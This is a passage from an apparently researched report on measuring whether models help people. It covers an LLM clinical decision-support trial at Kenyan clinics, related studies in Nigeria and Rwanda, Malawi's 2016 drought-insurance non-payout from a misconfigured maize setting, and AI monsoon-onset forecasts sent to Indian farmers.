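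### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) judged the tool mainly by patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 patients who visited between April and July 2025. Interviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients after three and 14 days, and lost touch with only about 1% of them.

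The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the clinician was in, and a third decided if they could not agree.

Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of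 those in the other.

The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results don't show whether there is a small benefit or none.

The notes were again better with the tool. Across 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no difference in several specific decisions, including how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or gave antibiotics for a fever (few patients had one).

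In the trial, the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the tool group. That comparison was not part of the original plan, and it leaves out the cost of the software and training.

### Why patients may not feel the difference

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits where clinicians didn't have the tool, but only about one patient in 23 was not feeling better eight days later. Most of the errors therefore had no effect that a patient would report by then.

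If an error raised a patient's chance of still feeling unwell from 1.5% to 6.5%, reducing errors from 56.6% to 49.4% of visits would lower the share of patients still unwell from about 4.3% to 4.0%. Even with errors this harmful, a study would need about 96,000 patients to detect the improvement reliably.

That figure comes from a standard formula. If an outcome affects a share p₁ of patients without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is about

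7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors rate the treatment as an error | 56.6% | 49.4% | 1,500 |
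| Patient not feeling better | 4.3% | 3.8% | 49,000 |
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 |
| Treatment failure, cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 22,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, cut by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 110,000 |

A real study needs more people, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The trial multiplied its sample size by 1.5 to allow for this, and aimed for 9,000 patients on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failures. That is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

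Better notes can also be mistaken for better care. The doctors who rated errors saw only the notes, so they could count an omission when a clinician had asked about a cough but hadn't written down the answer. The tool encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, where missing details matter most. Longer notes probably don't explain the whole result, because the raters also found fewer wrong diagnoses and unsuitable medicines.

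Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic for a cold may be satisfied to get one, even though it won't help.

### When clinicians ignored the advice

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had done this. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of these visits. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of these the clinician adopted at least part of the harmful advice. In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up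 found no patients harmed by the advice.

Penda then made the checks automatic and spent months adjusting the thresholds. Missing vital signs always triggered a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered so many red alerts that clinicians would have had to drastically change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed that rule. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

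Even so, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final verdict on any part of the record was red. It could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool because the model also checked their notes but hid the results. In the first month, the rate was 35–40% in both groups.

Penda's managers thought the alerts were mostly sound, so they appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how their rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Doctors' ratings showed a 4% reduction in treatment errors in the first month, which could have been chance, and a 13% reduction afterwards.

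The alert count had become a target. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes, and Korom and colleagues do not report how often each happened. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. There was no such pattern for tests, so pushing clinicians to clear red alerts about tests may not have improved their choice of tests.

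By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates had reached zero, which is not ideal because the advice is sometimes wrong. The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate.

Korom and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the notes. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the gap, since clinicians had been revising their notes in response to a similar model. A clinic that used a language model to grade its own progress could therefore overestimate how much it had improved.

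The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and clinicians fully followed only 20% of the red alerts that the physicians reviewed, so its results may understate what the tool could do with coaching. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from the tool, since Penda had offered the first version in 2024 and the 2025 study ended four days before the trial began. Agweyu and colleagues also note that Penda's standards were already high and that newer models are likely to do better.

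### Nigeria and Rwanda

Reviewers who see only the notes can reach different conclusions from doctors who see the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and then revised it after reading a language model's advice. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated each patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

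The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the advice improved care in 95% of cases. The doctors who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The advice did reduce the share of plans that left out a needed medicine, by 2.5 percentage points from 38%.

Academic physicians also reviewed the written notes for 59 patients. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. For the same patients, the clinic's doctors saw a reduction of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. These cases are not typical, because the study picked ones where the clinic's doctors had rated the original plan as harmful or had seen a large change in harm between the two plans.

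The disagreement seems to be mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic's doctors may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the pills.

The advice had mixed effects on laboratory testing. It removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. It added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive. About 11% of the patients screened had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The advice also added 15 tests for urinary infection, of which one was positive. These cost about 50 cents each, so they could still be worth paying for if patients' time and unnecessary antibiotics are not a concern. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant change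 in how often the plans gave the wrong treatment for these three conditions, but they found weak evidence that the advice led health workers to prescribe more drugs that the doctor had not chosen. The plans were never used to treat anyone, so health workers may have been more careless or more cautious than usual.

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. On a rated subset, language models gave better answers than local clinicians at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per response. This is good evidence that the models know a lot of medicine, but even an answer that costs very little to produce can lead to an expensive and unnecessary test.

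### Measuring whether patients are better off

Deaths and hospital admissions would be the most convincing measure for the tool as a whole. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and about 60% met the 2025 study's criteria, so reaching Mateen's 139,000 patients would take around seven months. Finding out what happened to them would be harder. The trial's phone calls reached nearly everyone, but repeating them for 15 times as many people would be expensive. Linking clinic records to hospital and death records would be cheaper, if those records were complete enough.

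A study that compared only the visits that trigger a red alert would need fewer patients, because the tool has more opportunity to help in those visits. However, clinicians with the tool learn to avoid red alerts, so the flagged visits in the two groups would soon stop being comparable. Researchers could instead show or hide each alert at random, but hiding a warning can be hard to justify. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after the model raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the tool group died after the model raised red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

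For long-lasting conditions, clinics could measure health directly in much smaller studies. The doctors in Kano disagreed about whether extra treatment for high blood pressure would help, and measuring the patients' blood pressure six months later would do much to settle the question.

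## Drought insurance in Malawi

In 2015 Malawi's government paid nearly $5 million for a drought insurance policy. A severe drought followed, but the insurer at first paid nothing because its model estimated that the drought had affected only about 20,000 people. The government's assessment found that 6.5 million people needed food aid.

The model, Africa RiskView, applies fixed rules to rainfall data and does not use machine learning. But a rule-based model depends on its specification as much as a trained one does. People had to enter which kind of maize Malawians grew, and the information they entered was out of date.

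### Paying by an index

Ordinary crop insurance pays for a loss after someone has confirmed it. Index insurance pays according to a measurement, such as rainfall, regardless of what happened in a particular field. Nobody has to inspect farms, so insurers can pay quickly and at low cost. Farmers also can't trigger a payout by neglecting their crops, since they don't control the rain.

The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the index doesn't match the actual loss. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, describes an earlier four-year scheme in which Malawi's government bought cover tied to a national average drought index. The scheme never paid out, despite droughts, because whenever one part of the country was dry, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average up.

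The 2015 policy came from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency founded in 2012, whose insurance company sells index insurance to governments. ARC intends its payouts to arrive before other aid and to cover only part of a disaster's cost.

### From rainfall to a payout

Africa RiskView starts with satellite estimates of rainfall in each ten-day period. The version for Malawi assumed that farmers sowed maize as soon as 20 mm fell within ten days. From then on the model keeps a water account for the crop. Rain comes in, the crop takes what it needs at its stage of growth, and the soil stores up to 50 mm of the surplus. At the end of the season, the model calculates an index that is, in essence,

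100 × (water the crop received / water the crop needed).

The model then compares each district's index with its median over the last five seasons. Where the index is below the median, the model uses data on the local population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought has affected. It multiplies that number by the cost of helping one person. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, a World Bank technical note (Bavandi, 2017), lists this cost as $42 in Malawi's settings.

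Malawi's policy paid only if the modelled cost exceeded $58.58 million, which corresponds to about 1.39 million people. Reeves calculates that it paid about 27 cents for each dollar above that, up to a maximum of $30 million. The table applies these terms to different numbers of people.

| Count of people affected | Number | Modelled cost | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa RiskView, original settings | 20,594 | $0.9 million | nothing |
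| Africa RiskView, corrected maize variety | about 2 million | about $89 million | $8.1 million |
| If the model had matched the government's assessment | 6.5 million | $273 million | $30 million |

### The 2015/16 season

Government experts told Reeves that they had advised against buying the policy. Officials also said they had begun talks with ARC believing that the World Bank would pay the premium, which came to $4.7 million.

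A record El Niño then brought drought to most of Malawi. The president declared a state of emergency in April 2016, and in May an assessment by the government and United Nations agencies found that 24 of the 28 districts were short of food. Africa RiskView estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people, all in two districts in the centre of the country, although field studies had found that the south was worst hit.

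Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi* reports that the government disputed the result and asked for a reassessment. ARC first checked the satellite rainfall data against Malawi's rain gauges and found that they agreed. It then commissioned a household survey from researchers at an agricultural university in Lilongwe. They found that about 60% of the maize was a hybrid that matures in 90 days, but the model was set for maize that takes 120 to 140 days.

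With the shorter season, the estimate rose to about two million people. ARC issued an amended policy and announced the payout on 14 November 2016 (African Risk Capacity, 2016). The money reached Malawi in January 2017. Under the original plan, it would have arrived in May 2016, in time to start distributing food by August. The government was trying to raise $395 million for the response, so the payout covered about 2% of the cost.

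### One season, two kinds of maize

ARC explained that the long-cycle maize survived the drought and the short-cycle maize failed, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance 'too little, too late' for Malawi drought, report finds*. This may seem odd, because the short-cycle maize needs rain for only three months, while the long-cycle maize needs it for more than four.

An invented rainfall calendar shows how it can happen. Farmers sow both kinds on 1 December, and the soil stores up to 50 mm of rain that the crop doesn't use straight away. All amounts are in millimetres.

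| Period | Rain | 90-day maize needs | 90-day maize gets | 130-day maize needs | 130-day maize gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 110 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 1–20 January | 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 21 January–10 February | 10 | 120 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 11–28 February | 120 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| March | 140 | – | – | 120 | 120 |
| 1–10 April | 20 | – | – | 20 | 20 |
| Whole season | 460 | 340 | 240 | 440 | 420 |

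The index is 71 for the 90-day maize and 95 for the 130-day maize. The dry spell comes around the time the 90-day maize flowers, when it needs the most water, and the crop gets a sixth of what it needs. The 130-day maize has used less of the soil water, and it flowers after the rain returns. The March rain comes too late for the 90-day maize, which has finished growing.

The 90-day maize might do even worse than its index suggests. Africa RiskView accounts for the crop's higher mid-season water needs but, as Reeves points out, not for the extra harm a shortage does at a sensitive stage.

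The result could be the opposite in another year. If rain fell steadily until the end of February and then stopped, the 90-day maize would be ready to harvest and the 130-day maize would dry out. Assuming the wrong variety doesn't always make the model underestimate a drought, so adding a fixed percentage couldn't have corrected the error.

### Was only the input wrong?

ARC concluded that Africa RiskView was "a robust modelling platform" and that the fault lay in the crop data. Reeves replies that the model needed too many assumptions of this kind and left out important causes of hunger.

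The five-year comparison was one of the disputed assumptions. Most of the previous five years had been drier than the historical average, which lowered the standard for a normal season, and only two districts fell below it. A ten-year comparison would have included more districts. The sowing rule was also disputed. If a dry spell followed 20 mm of rain, the model treated the crop as growing, but a farmer might have lost the seed. The model also used average temperatures, although the season was hot and crops lost more water than usual.

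ARC admitted several of these weaknesses in a private presentation that Reeves quotes. It said such errors usually cancel out, but in Malawi they had all pushed the estimate in the same direction, which it called a "perfect storm". An early ARC analysis had found that changing the maize variety raised the estimate too little to trigger a payout. ARC later said the variety was the critical factor, but six months after the announcement Reeves could find no public analysis showing how the estimate responded to each change.

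The survey is good evidence that the crop setting was wrong, because the researchers asked farmers what they had planted, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of the model was right. ARC was looking for the cause of a result that everyone knew was too low, and it had reason to stop looking once the corrected estimate seemed plausible. A better test would be to keep the new settings unchanged and see how well they performed in later seasons.

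The corrected estimate was still less than a third of the government's figure, but the two measure different things. Africa RiskView is meant to count people affected by one season's lack of rain. The government counted everyone who would be short of food, including people still suffering from the floods and drought of 2015 and people who could no longer afford maize (prices had risen by more than 60%). An insurer can reasonably leave these causes out of a drought policy, but this policy made no allowance for families who had already lost one harvest and were the least able to cope with losing another.

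### How much the settings matter

In a note that ARC had requested, Bavandi measured how much the estimates changed with the model's settings. For Malawi, he changed one setting at a time and ran the model on the 1984 to 2016 seasons. Under the standard settings, the modelled cost averaged $78 million in years with large losses. Among the plausible changes, the length of the growing season mattered most and could move the estimate by about $115 million, followed by the sowing rule and the soil's capacity to hold water. Together, the top three settings moved the estimate by an average of $60 million.

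When several settings were changed together in realistic ways, the estimate stayed within $50 million of the standard one in about two-thirds of the large-loss years. That is a wide range for an insurance policy. Malawi's policy would pay about $5 million for a modelled cost of $78 million, about $19 million if that cost were $50 million higher, and nothing if it were $50 million lower.

These tests measure the model's stability, not its accuracy. With the standard settings, the model's estimates came within 13%, on average, of the recorded costs of past large droughts. A fairly close match was to be expected, because experts had chosen those settings partly because they reproduced past droughts.

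### Who chose the maize

African Risk Capacity (ARC) described the model as "customised by Malawi" in its announcement. In an undated explanation of basis risk, ARC says that a working group of national experts, supported by ARC staff, spends a year adjusting the settings and comparing the results with records of past droughts. According to Reeves, the government and ARC agreed on the maize variety.

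The procedure may have encouraged the mistake. ARC's early analysis suggested that the experts had focused on matching past droughts rather than current farming. Long-cycle maize may well have been the right choice for most of the years in the historical records. Kenya's health insurance formula, which uses a 2021 survey, has a similar weakness.

The government was well placed to notice the change because it subsidised hybrid seed and had advisers promoting it. ARC says no data were available when the experts chose the settings. But farmers knew what they had planted, and a modest survey before the season could have recorded it, as the university's survey did afterwards. Reeves interviewed villagers who had never heard of ARC.

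The error was difficult to correct once the season was over. ARC confirmed to Reeves that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. The German government, one of ARC's main funders, opposed setting any precedent for negotiating payouts when the agreed conditions had not been met. This objection is serious. Index insurance pays quickly largely because nobody has to argue about the loss, and an insurer that reopened the index after every disputed season would lose much of that speed.

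ARC also had to pay for its correction itself. *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020) explains that the companies insuring ARC against large payouts had agreed to the original settings, so they did not cover the payment to Malawi. The paper recommends that governments and ARC agree in advance what to do when the index misses a disaster. It also suggests updating the settings during the season, for example with farmers' smartphone pictures of their crops. Such pictures would have shown the difference between the two kinds of maize months before the harvest.

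### Changes and disputes since 2016

African Risk Capacity's *Lessons Learned* (2017) lists the changes made after the Malawi case. ARC now reviews each insured country's settings every year, and a country can use different crops for different areas and more than one sowing rule. A committee checks the settings, and end-of-season reports compare the model's estimates with information collected on the ground. ARC acknowledged that the model still did not account for the effects of consecutive droughts or higher food prices.

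*Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Hillier, Ward and colleagues, 2022) found that problems with the drought model had led member states to lose trust in it and in payout decisions. It recommended a fundamental external review. Kramer and colleagues had compared modelled costs with historical ones and found a reasonably strong correlation in countries including Senegal, Burkina Faso and Zimbabwe, but a weak or very uncertain one in many others. In Ghana they had only one year to compare.

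Mismatches between the model and losses on the ground still delay payouts. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 drought payouts between 2020 and 2023. The median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days excluding countries with such mismatches. African Risk Capacity (ARC) aims to pay within 30 days of a trigger. Ward and colleagues attribute some of the delay to "negotiated" payments. They repeat the call for an outside review and ask for a standard, faster way to handle mismatches.

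Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17 but later took out insurance again. After another El Niño brought drought to southern Africa in 2024, Malawi received a payout of $11.2 million, enough to support food aid for about 235,000 households, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*. Zimbabwe was due $31.8 million after asking for $430 million in humanitarian aid, The Independent reported under the same headline, and Zambia and Mozambique also expected payouts. The African Development Bank had helped pay the premiums, according to a statement on ReliefWeb.

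These payouts show that the model can detect a severe regional drought, but not that it correctly estimated how many people were affected in each country. A drought this severe is also an easier test than a season that harms one variety of maize and spares another.

ARC has since added a policy that pays when forecasts predict a drought, so that farmers have time to replant. For the 2024/25 season, Malawi received about $3.1 million from its ordinary policy and $311,000 from the forecast-based one, according to Artemis' *ARC pays out $3.3m as Malawi's parametric drought insurance triggers*.

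### Estimating harvests in India

An insurer can avoid guessing the crop variety by measuring the harvest. India has tried both approaches. Under its weather-based scheme, farmers received only 40% of what insurers collected in premiums and subsidies over eight years, according to figures cited by Reeves. The main national scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, instead pays when the average yield in an area falls below a threshold. Officials estimate the yield by harvesting and weighing the crop on sample plots.

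Measuring plots is slow, and people with an interest in the result can interfere. In 2023 the government began to combine the plot measurements with satellite-based estimates for rice and wheat, giving the satellite estimates a weight of 30%. Some of the approved methods use machine learning.

A learned estimate can reintroduce the shrinkage seen in poverty maps, overstating yields where the harvest was worst. Suppose the threshold is 2 tonnes per hectare and the yield measured on the plots is 1.2 tonnes, a shortfall of 40%. If a model estimates 1.6 tonnes, the combined estimate is 1.32 tonnes, and farmers receive 34% of the insured sum instead of 40%. With the model alone, they would receive 20%.

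The model could also repeat the error made in Malawi if farmers switched to a variety that looked different in satellite images or yielded less grain for the same amount of leaf. An average accuracy figure could hide both problems, because most areas have an ordinary harvest in most years. A better test of whether the insurance pays when farmers need it would compare the satellite estimates with plot measurements only in areas where the crop failed.

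## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Models with good average accuracy can also mislead farmers before they sow. AI weather models are trained to minimise the average error of short global forecasts, and researchers mostly rank them on similar measures, such as errors in air pressure and temperature. But a farmer in central India needs to know, weeks ahead, when lasting rain will begin. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of that date to about 38 million farmers, using AI models that researchers had chosen and adapted to predict it.

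Roughly half of India's cultivated area depends on rain alone, according to *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). If a farmer there sows after the first good rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die and the farmer has to buy seed again. Sowing too late shortens the growing season.

### When the monsoon has really started

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) began with an agricultural definition of monsoon onset from the climate researchers Moron and Robertson. Onset is the first day of the first five-day wet spell after 1 April that brings at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place. To rule out false starts, the spell doesn't count if any ten-day period in the next 30 days brings less than 5 mm in total.

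An invented rainfall series shows why average error is a poor guide to the onset date. To fit the definition into ten days, suppose that onset requires three wet days in a row with at least 30 mm in total, not followed by a three-day period with less than 5 mm. The rain continues after day 10.

| Rain in mm | Day 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average error | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
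| Actual | 12 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 16 | – | Day 8 |
| Forecast A | 11 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 2.4 | Day 1 |
| Forecast B | 20 | 24 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 28 | 25 | 5.5 | Day 8 |

Forecast A has less than half the average error of forecast B, but it predicts drizzle during the dry spell, so a farmer who relies on it sows a week too early. Forecast B greatly overstates the rain on every wet day but still gives the right sowing date. Training on average error can encourage forecasts like A, because a model that can't predict which days will be dry hedges by predicting a little rain on all of them, much as wealth models hedge toward the average.

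### How the models ranked

Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used forecasts starting twice a week from early May, so that the test would include any false alarms long before the rains. They compared the predicted monsoon onset dates with rain-gauge records in ten areas of central India, each about 400 km across. To be useful, a model had to predict the onset more accurately than the average onset date from past years did.

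Checking for a false start requires a forecast that runs 30 days past the onset, further than current models can reliably predict. For the test, the researchers therefore replaced the dry-spell condition with a simpler rule that counted the first wet spell after 2 June as the onset. That is the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala in the far south. The rule removes about 74% of false starts, but it misses the onset when a season really begins in May.

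For onsets up to 15 days away, most models were about two days more accurate than the historical average. At 16 to 30 days, most were no more accurate than the average. No model was best on every measure and in every region, and Masiwal and colleagues write that there were too few seasons to rank the models definitively. Two models were chosen, partly for practical reasons, yet the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth announced that they "best predicted the monsoon".

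| AI model | Why the team chose or rejected it |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (Google) | Chosen: useful several weeks ahead and quick to run |
| AIFS (European Centre) | Chosen: low error, few missed seasons and quick to run |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | Good scores, but needed about 100 times as much computing, so the team could test it on fewer years |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Too weak beyond two weeks |
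| FuXi | Competitive average error, but in some years it never predicted an onset |
| FuXi-S2S | The team could not run it on live data |

### Adding what farmers already know

By late June, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the monsoon hasn't started. The historical average ignores this, so a forecast can beat it without telling the farmer anything new. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a stricter baseline that updates the historical record as the season goes on:

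P(onset next week, given none so far) = P(onset next week) / P(onset later than today).

Based on past years, the monsoon has a 9% chance of starting in the week after 26 June in one area of southern India. If the rains haven't come by 26 June, that chance rises to 42%, which implies that they start after that date in about 21% of years.

On their own, the AI models beat this baseline only for the first week. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined the models with the baseline, using a form of logistic regression that gives the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks or later. Its inputs include the updated historical probabilities and each AI model's predicted wettest five days and driest ten days. The regression can give a predicted wet spell less weight at times of year when early rain usually fails. This restores the dry-spell condition without a 60-day rainfall forecast.

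They scored the result with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if onset came that week, 0 if not). They tested each year from 2000 to 2024 with a model fitted to the other years. The combined forecast was about 15% better than the stricter baseline one week ahead, and a smaller advantage remained up to four weeks ahead.

The researchers sent probabilities because the right decision depends on things that only the farmer knows. Let p be the chance that an early rain fails, G the gain from sowing now instead of waiting if the rain lasts, and L the loss if it doesn't. Sowing now pays on average if

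(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L).

Suppose two farmers would each gain 3,000 rupees by sowing early if the rain holds. The first would lose 6,000 rupees if it failed, so sowing early pays on average only if the risk of failure is below 33%. The second would have to borrow for new seed and would lose 12,000, which lowers the threshold to 20%. If the forecast puts the risk at 25%, the first farmer should sow early and the second should wait. A message that gave everyone the same advice would be wrong for one of them.

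### The 2025 season

The ministry had tried onset forecasts with 9.45 million farmers in 2024, according to PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. PxD, a nonprofit that sends farmers advice by phone, designed the 2025 messages and tested them with farmers. The ministry sent weekly texts in 13 states, and ETV Bharat (2025) reports that nearly a million more farmers got voice messages.

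The monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early. Five days later it stopped moving north for more than two weeks, while much of central India was dry. A farmer who took the early arrival in the south as a signal to sow could have lost the seed.

In forecasts that started on 20 May, both AI models predicted the pause. The table shows how each model did across the ten central areas without the historical adjustment. False alarms include predicted onsets that were more than three days off, or more than five days off at the longer range.

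| 2025 onset | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days ahead: average error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False-alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Missed onsets | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| 16–30 days ahead: average error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False-alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Missed onsets | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

These runs used weather data that become available only after a few days, but runs on live data gave broadly similar results. The AI models were clearly better than the historical average in the first two weeks, but after that AIFS was worse than the historical average.

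The combined forecasts' Brier score was about 20% better than the historical average's, compared with 5 to 10% better in the earlier years. The gap grew mostly because the historical average was less accurate in an unusual year, while the combined forecasts were about as accurate as usual. The team posted each forecast publicly when it was made, so this is a fair test, though it covers only one season.

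Aitken and colleagues exclude late messages from the score because such messages don't reflect the model's skill, but farmers still received forecasts of an onset that had already happened. Of the 28 areas that received forecasts, seven had their agricultural onset before the first message. In five others, one message went out one to three days after the onset. The ministry kept sending forecasts to an area until the India Meteorological Department, which uses a different definition of onset, had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of it.

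### The 2026 season

In May 2026 the department launched its own AI-based onset forecasts. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that they cover 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, in 15 states and one union territory. The forecasts extend up to four weeks ahead, and the department updates them every Wednesday. Until then, it had forecast onset weeks ahead only for Kerala, where the monsoon's arrival has little correlation with onset in the rest of the country. Elsewhere it forecast the monsoon's advance only one to three days ahead.

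The department expected the monsoon in Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. By mid-June it had stalled, with rainfall 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India (Sangomla, *India's monsoon has hit a pause*, 2026). July was wetter, and the shortfall was about 12% in early August (Sharma, *Monsoon Reaches Halfway Mark*, 2026). On 21 August, 117 of the 262 districts that officials had identified as vulnerable to a weak monsoon were still short of rain (Hindustan Times, *Vast swathes of farmlands still short of rain despite late spells*, 2026).

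The block forecasts are a separate product from the Kerala forecast, so the nine-day miss in Kerala doesn't show that they failed. The department doesn't appear to have published a score for them. Outlook Business reports that a minister gave their margin of error as about four days, but this figure doesn't distinguish forecasts that were too early from those that were too late. A farmer may lose seed if the forecast is four days too early, but may lose little if it is four days too late. Farmers also could not have predicted a dry August from the onset date, even if it had been exactly right.

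### The Telangana trial

The best evidence that forecasts of the monsoon's onset help farmers comes from an earlier experiment in the southern state of Telangana, where the average farm covers one hectare. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. A German institute in Potsdam issued the forecast about 40 days before the expected onset. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that the forecast was right about 73% of the time when tested on the past fifty years.

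Before the season, the more optimistic farmers expected the monsoon about two and a half weeks earlier than the more pessimistic ones. The same forecast was therefore good news to some farmers and bad news to others, who learned that their growing season would be shorter than they had expected.

Farmers who got bad news from the forecast sowed nearly a quarter less land and bought about a third less fertiliser than farmers who had similar expectations but no forecast, according to Down To Earth's *How accurate long-range forecasts of monsoon onset can be climate adaptation tool*. They also earned less from farming and did more business outside it. Farmers who got good news planted more, spent more on inputs and did less outside business, and farm profits rose for those not hit by floods.

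Overall, the forecast raised a welfare index by 0.06 standard deviations. This is small, about the same as the gain from Togo's cash payments, though the two indices measure different things. Sending a forecast costs far less than sending cash.

The result may not carry over to the ministry's programme. Researchers visited the Telangana farmers and gave them one forecast well before the season, while the ministry sent weekly texts with forecasts up to four weeks ahead. Such short notice may be too late for farmers to change how much land they prepare, though still in time for them to delay sowing.

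### From a changed plan to a better income

The farmers who got bad news show why profit can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which has a 10% chance of happening. Insurance would change these incomes to 81 and 16. The farmer is averse to risk and values income at its square root, so insurance isn't worth buying without a forecast.

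Suppose a forecast gives a warning in one year out of five, and drought follows half of the warnings. The farmer buys insurance only after a warning. Average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but its average value to the farmer rises from 9.0 to 9.3. The farmer benefits as much as if a guaranteed income had risen from 81 to about 86.5. Researchers who measured only profit in a trial would conclude that the forecast did harm.

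Aitken and colleagues propose counting the farmers who change a decision instead. They prove that a changed decision indicates an expected benefit if the forecast probabilities are accurate, account for what farmers already know, and are correctly understood. But a farmer who misreads a text message may also change plans, and an agency that used the count as its target could raise it by making the messages more alarming.

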